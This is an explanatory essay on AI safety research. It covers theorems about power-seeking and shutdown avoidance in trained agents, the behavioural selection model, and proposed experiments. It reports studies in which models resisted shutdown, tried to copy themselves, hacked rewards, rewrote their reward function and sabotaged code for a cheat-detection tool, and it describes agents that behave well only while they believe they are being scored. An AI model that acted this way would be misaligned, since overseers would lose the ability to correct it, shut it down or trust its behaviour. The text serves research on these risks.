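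One objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should eventually produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, a policy that heads for red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't organise their lives around having as many as possible.

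Another objection appeals to proofs that certain algorithms eventually reach the optimal policy. Those proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real-world agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Some critics argue that Turner's argument covers too narrow a class of algorithms. An agent that can predict the results of its actions, and has a concept of reward, might plan to get more of it. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about agents that pursue rewards. Turner has partly accepted this point. In 2022, he assumed that a network early in training would have no computations about reward for the algorithm to strengthen, but a pretrained language model has the concept before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than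 he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

He also distinguishes pursuing reward from most of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to score well. It may have done this out of habit or because it values the score, and these explanations predict different behavior when there is no score.

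This argument weakens the 2021 theorem on optimal policies most, because the optimal policy for a reward function is a poor guide to the behaviour of a network that doesn't pursue that reward. The retargetability theorem can treat the reward function as an input to training, without assuming that the network adopts it as a goal. Its condition may therefore hold for the outcomes that the evaluator scores during training, but we still need an account of generalisation to extend the result to the new maze.

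### Turner's later view of his theorems

Turner has become a severe critic of his own work. When he presented the retargetability paper to other AI safety researchers, he wrote that, unlike its predecessor, it might apply to realistic agents. By 2023, he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems. In October 2024, he said he was proud of the mathematics but unhappy that the papers treated reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes imagined retracting the first paper so that nobody would use optimal policies to predict what training produces.

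Turner's change of mind is partly about counting arguments. He endorses a comparison with adding four-digit numbers. If we include numbers with leading zeros, there are 100 million pairs to add and 19,999 possible answers. A training set of 992 problems doesn't fix a function's answers to the other pairs, so a function chosen at random from all those that fit the set would, on average, get only about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. Yet a neural network trained on 992 problems generalised to new ones. Training favours some functions so strongly that the number of functions with a property is a poor guide to whether the trained network will have it. Turner includes his own two power-seeking papers among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant.

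This comparison removes one reason to expect trained models to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that they will accept it. Turner still gave power-seeking a reasonably large probability in 2023, and he thinks the theorems may be relevant to agents that plan with an internal utility function. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had told him years earlier that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that not listening had been a serious error. Ngo had also warned that the goals an agent learns may be very different from its reward function, and Turner agreed even then that this was important.

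He has since suggested another way a trained model might come to seek power. If gaining resources or influence helped with many training tasks, training might strengthen the habit of gaining them, and the model might then do so even when it serves no larger plan. One commenter answered that this would look the same as ordinary prudence, like keeping some savings without knowing what they are for. The difference matters somewhat for a selection loop, because a habit could carry over from training to a new situation where power is useless, whereas an agent that seeks power only as a means would have no reason to seek it there.

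### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the retargetability theorem to learned goals instead of training rewards. They accept that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and that its goal is not drawn at random from all possible goals, because training shapes it. They ask what to expect if the goal is drawn at random from those that training did not rule out.

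They divide the states of the environment into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. They represent a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. A goal is training-compatible if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action according to that goal. The set of all such goals is the training-compatible goal set.

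One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to play competently, but for a goal that its designers didn't intend.

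If we swap the values that a training-compatible goal gives to two unvisited states, the values of the visited states stay the same, so the new goal gives the same rewards on the training data. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible. The set of training-compatible goals is therefore closed under permutations of the unvisited states, although most permutations that involve visited states would produce goals outside the set.

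That conclusion also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, for instance because the new level starts separately. The paper doesn't list this condition. Suppose a training level has a door that the agent could open but never does. If a goal puts a large enough reward behind the door, ignoring the door is no longer the best action, so the goal is not compatible with the agent's behaviour. Moving a large value there can therefore remove a goal from the set of compatible goals.

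The permuted parameter here is the learned goal, which changes what the count means. Permuting the goal's values for the new states describes another agent that, as far as we can tell from the training data, the same training run could have produced, since the agent received the same rewards whichever goal it learned. This holds even if the designer wrote a single evaluator and never considered another.

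### The shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a state it has never visited. One action there always leads to a terminal shutdown state, which the agent has also never visited. Set A contains only this action, and set B contains all the others, which lead to other states.

The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, meaning states to which the agent can be certain of returning again and again. A room where it can stay for ever is the simplest case. For each recurrent state, let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted:

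V = the expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹ over all steps t at which the agent is in that state

where γ is the discount rate. If γ is close enough to 1, V is greater than 1. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, so shutdown has the equivalent of V = 1.

Suppose shutdown is best under some compatible goal. It must then be at least as good as going to the room and staying there, so

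r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(room) > r(room)

If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth V × r(shutdown) and shutdown is worth only r(room). The room is now better, so an agent with the new goal avoids shutdown. We can do the same with every other recurrent state for which V is greater than 1, and if there are n of them, we get n swaps. Each moves the high value from shutdown to a different state. Two different swaps can never give the same goal, because each of the two high values would then have to be larger than the other.

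So the agent's choice is n-retargetable, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit lead it to avoid shutdown, apart from ties. With three suitable rooms, the fraction is at least three-quarters.

The discount rate determines how many rooms qualify. If the agent reaches a room at step t and stays there, V is γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ). The table shows how far away a qualifying room can be.

| Discount rate γ | Latest step at which the agent can arrive |
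|---|---|
| .5 | 1 |
| .9 | 22 |
| .99 | 459 |

A far-sighted agent has many more states that the high value could move to, which is why Krakovna and Kramar find a stronger tendency as the discount rate rises.

### What the assumptions do

The theorem assumes a finite environment, a high discount rate and rewards that are never negative. It also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, drawn at random from the compatible ones, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar list all of these as simplifications they would like later work to relax.

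How often shutdown is the best choice depends heavily on whether rewards are positive or negative. Suppose an agent can shut down, which gives a reward once, or stay in one of three adjacent rooms. With a discount rate of .9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is more than ten times that of every room, which happens about once in 4,000 draws. If the rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, staying in a room multiplies its penalty by ten, and shutdown is best 86 percent of the time.

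We may not be able to tell from training which of these two cases applies. If all training episodes have the same length, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the same behaviour is optimal under both the original and the lowered rewards. In the new situation, the original rewards lead the agent to avoid shutdown, while the lowered rewards will usually lead it to shut itself down. We can rule out the lowered rewards by assuming that rewards are nonnegative, but not from the training data.

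The agent also collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues assume that an agent stays in a final state and receives the same reward for ever. Under their convention, shutdown would be best one time in four in the same three rooms, instead of one time in 4,000. The guarantee of three-quarters holds in both cases, but most of the apparent strength of the tendency in this example comes from counting the shutdown reward only once.

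Indifference is another exception. If the agent has learned to value only coins and the new situation contains none, shutdown and every room are worth 0, so swapping the value of shutdown with that of a room changes nothing. The agent might do anything, including shut itself down. Such a goal has probability zero if we draw rewards from a continuous range, but it is a natural one for an agent to learn from coins.

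Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new state as well, which brings back the optimality requirement that Turner and Tadepalli had removed. A network that pursues a goal well in familiar mazes may pursue it poorly in unfamiliar ones. The proof could probably allow for some suboptimal actions, as long as swapping two rewards still changed which action the agent preferred, but we would have to show this for the learned agent rather than for its training loop.

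The assumption that a trained model's goal is a random choice among those compatible with its training is harder to defend. In an exchange with Krakovna, Turner described a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When experimenters put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top right corner. A randomly chosen compatible goal would hardly ever produce either behaviour, since it could just as well reward reaching the bottom left square.

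Krakovna replied that the theorem isn't meant to predict which goal an agent learns, only what most of the possible goals have in common. Turner agreed that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but denied that they are realistic. Krakovna's reply is somewhat convincing for the mouse, because the mouse can reach neither the cheese nor the corner after it is switched off. But we know this from looking at the two goals the network seems to have learned. If training had taught the mouse to stop whenever a light turned red, we could not have told from a count of all compatible goals that this one was different.

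Krakovna also said that the result assumes standard reinforcement learning and isn't intended for language models. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad includes it among the recent theorems, many of which he thinks share a set of problems. He objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permuted ones. This objection is somewhat weaker here than against the earlier theorems because training did not rule out the permuted goals, though they may not all be equally easy to learn.

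### Tracing what gets selected

An alternative is to keep the evaluator fixed and ask which patterns of thought it would cause training to select. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed this approach in 2025 and called it the behavioural selection model. A pattern of thought leads to behaviour, and some consequences of that behaviour cause training to strengthen the pattern, so we should expect to find patterns whose behaviour led to their own selection.

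Policies with quite different motivations can pass this test. One may pursue reward, and another may have habits that happen to score well. A third may seek influence after training and score well because a high score helps it survive training. If all three behave identically during training, the evaluator can't distinguish them, and their relative frequency depends on how easily the network acquires each one.

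Suppose 99 percent of an online shop's candidate agents let the owner switch them off and 1 percent would resist. If the owner never tries to switch off an agent in training, both kinds have the same fitness, so under the replicator formula from earlier, 1 percent would still resist after a thousand rounds. If the owner does try, and resistance lowers an agent's fitness by 5 percent each round, the share that would resist falls to about .006 percent after a hundred rounds. If an agent earns more by staying on, selection pushes that share up.

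The table compares this approach with a count of compatible goals.

| What happens in training | Count of compatible goals | Behavioural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to switch the agent off | Most goals lead it to avoid shutdown | Depends on which patterns were common to begin with |
| The evaluator penalises resistance | Theorem does not apply, since shutdown is a visited state | Resistance becomes rare in training, except where the agent can hide it |
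| Agents that stay on score higher | Theorem does not apply, for the same reason | Avoiding shutdown becomes common |

The two approaches differ most clearly in the first row. Counting possibilities predicts that the network will avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many. Behavioural selection makes no prediction until we know which patterns the network starts with.

Behavioural selection is also a reason to be careful about the second row. An agent that wants influence later may comply when resisting would lower its score, and resist when it believes nobody is scoring it. The evaluator then selects for compliance during training without selecting against the motive for resisting. Designers can't remove this uncertainty by adding more tests of the same kind if the agent can recognise them.

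The behavioural selection model uses the evaluator the designer actually wrote, so it avoids the problem of how likely the permuted ones are, but it doesn't show whether most evaluators would lead to the same result. Causes of selection are more useful for predicting whether a particular company's training will make its model resist shutdown. The orbit count addresses the broader question of whether a wide range of evaluators would produce that behaviour.

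### Experiments on trained models

Experiments have shown that behaviour learned in training can spread to new situations. None of the experiments below varies the evaluator in the way the retargetability theorem requires.

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether more reinforcement learning leads to more instrumental behaviour. They compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which was trained extensively with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with models whose training relied on human ratings. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But models from different training pipelines also differ in many other ways, including their data and abilities. Each model also represents a single evaluator. Even a perfectly controlled comparison of this kind would measure the effect of more selection under one evaluator, whereas the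 theorem compares many evaluators under the same amount of selection.

In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several smaller models on more than a thousand examples of exploiting a flawed grading method. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Afterwards, the models also cheated on new kinds of task and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also sometimes tried to evade shutdown, which was unrelated to the examples. This is quite strong evidence that a narrow habit can spread. However, the models learned by imitating examples, so training involved no evaluator to permute, and nobody trained a comparison model to imitate success under a permuted grading method.

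An experiment at Anthropic, also from 2025, did use reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary attackers. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

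The most informative result for our question came from changing the training prompt. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The evaluator rewarded the same cheating in both versions, so its scores cannot explain the difference in how the models generalised. A theorem whose only parameter is the evaluator would apply identically to both training runs. The experiment supports the view of Turner and of Krakovna and Kramar that we need to look at what the model learned from being rewarded. It doesn't test retargetability, because the researchers did not repeat the training with the rewards for cheating moved to other outcomes.

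An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested whether a model would move from mild gaming to changing its own reward function. Researchers trained the model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. At the end, it rewrote the reward function in fewer than one in 500 trials. Turner reads this as evidence that models don't pursue reward for its own sake. But a model that wanted to change its reward function might also do so this rarely, because it expected to be caught or seldom thought of doing it.

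Power-seeking can also spread to new situations. When experimenters fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of a scheming office worker, it showed power-seeking in many areas outside the office but little misalignment of other kinds. The examples directly taught it to seek power, whereas in the theorem power-seeking is a side effect of rewards for other things. An experiment that rewards or demonstrates power-seeking can't show how often that side effect occurs.

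### How to test retargetability directly

To test the theorem's condition, we would run the same loop many times, changing only the evaluator each time, and count the results. This is feasible with the feature weights discussed earlier, because four weights can be arranged in only 24 ways.

Suppose a simulated robot in a warehouse can carry one block, which may be red, blue, green or yellow. It can reach a red block immediately, but the other colours are further away, and the robot will shut down before reaching them unless it presses a button that delays shutdown. The evaluator gives 3 points for one colour, 2 for another, 1 for a third and none for the last. A is the outcome in which the robot finishes with a red block, and B is the set of outcomes in which it finishes with a block of another colour.

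A perfect maximiser would press the button in the 18 arrangements where red isn't worth the most, and leave it alone in the other six. A real training loop might behave differently, so we would train several robots under each arrangement and record how often they end in A and B. For each arrangement that favours A, we would check whether swapping red's weight with each of the other three makes the loop favour B. This measures both n-retargetability and the tendency that follows from it.

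The number of training runs matters when results are close. If a loop produces a robot in B 60 percent of the time and in A otherwise, ten runs give B a majority only about 63 percent of the time. A hundred runs do so about 97 percent of the time. A small experiment could easily misclassify several of the 24 arrangements.

Two controls would help to interpret the count. In one, every colour is worth the same, which shows what the robots do when the evaluator favours no block. In the other, the blue, green and yellow blocks are as close as the red one, so no robot needs the button. If robots still press it, the cause must be the generator or the training algorithm. Without these controls, a loop that always presses the button would look the same as one that presses it because of the weights, since both satisfy the theorem's condition.

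So far, this tests only the situation that the evaluator scores. To find out whether the tendency carries over, we would put all the finished robots, without further training, in a new building with a different layout and a different kind of off switch. If robots from the 18 arrangements avoid the switch and robots from the other six don't, the evaluator's influence has carried over to the new building. If all of them avoid it, they may have learned a general habit of staying on, or they may avoid any unfamiliar object. Putting a harmless switch of the same shape next to the real one would help distinguish these explanations.

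Testing the assumption about random goals needs another experiment. We would keep one arrangement of the weights and train a few hundred robots that differ only in their random starting weights and experiences. All of them should behave alike in the warehouse, so that their goals are compatible with the same training. If the new building has three rooms that meet the conditions of the shutdown theorem and the robots' goals are random, at least three-quarters of the robots should avoid the switch. A much lower share would count against the assumption, or against the idea that the robots pursue goals in the required sense. A share of three-quarters or more would be consistent with the assumption, but robots with a shared habit of avoiding switches would give the same result.

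For best-of-k sampling, the first part of the test takes much less compute, because the generator doesn't change. We could ask a language model for a thousand plans and reuse them to choose the best plan under each of the 24 arrangements. We would have to run the plans in a simulated environment where staying in operation makes some outcomes possible, and the evaluator would have to score those outcomes. Repeating the test with fresh samples would show whether the result depends on the particular thousand plans.

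Nobody seems to have published a test like this, either for best-of-k sampling or for trained policies. The particle-physics program search described earlier comes closest, but it covered only a few objectives, and none of its outcomes required power. The training experiments at Anthropic examine behaviour that matters for safety, in situations far from training, but they never change which outcomes the evaluator rewards.
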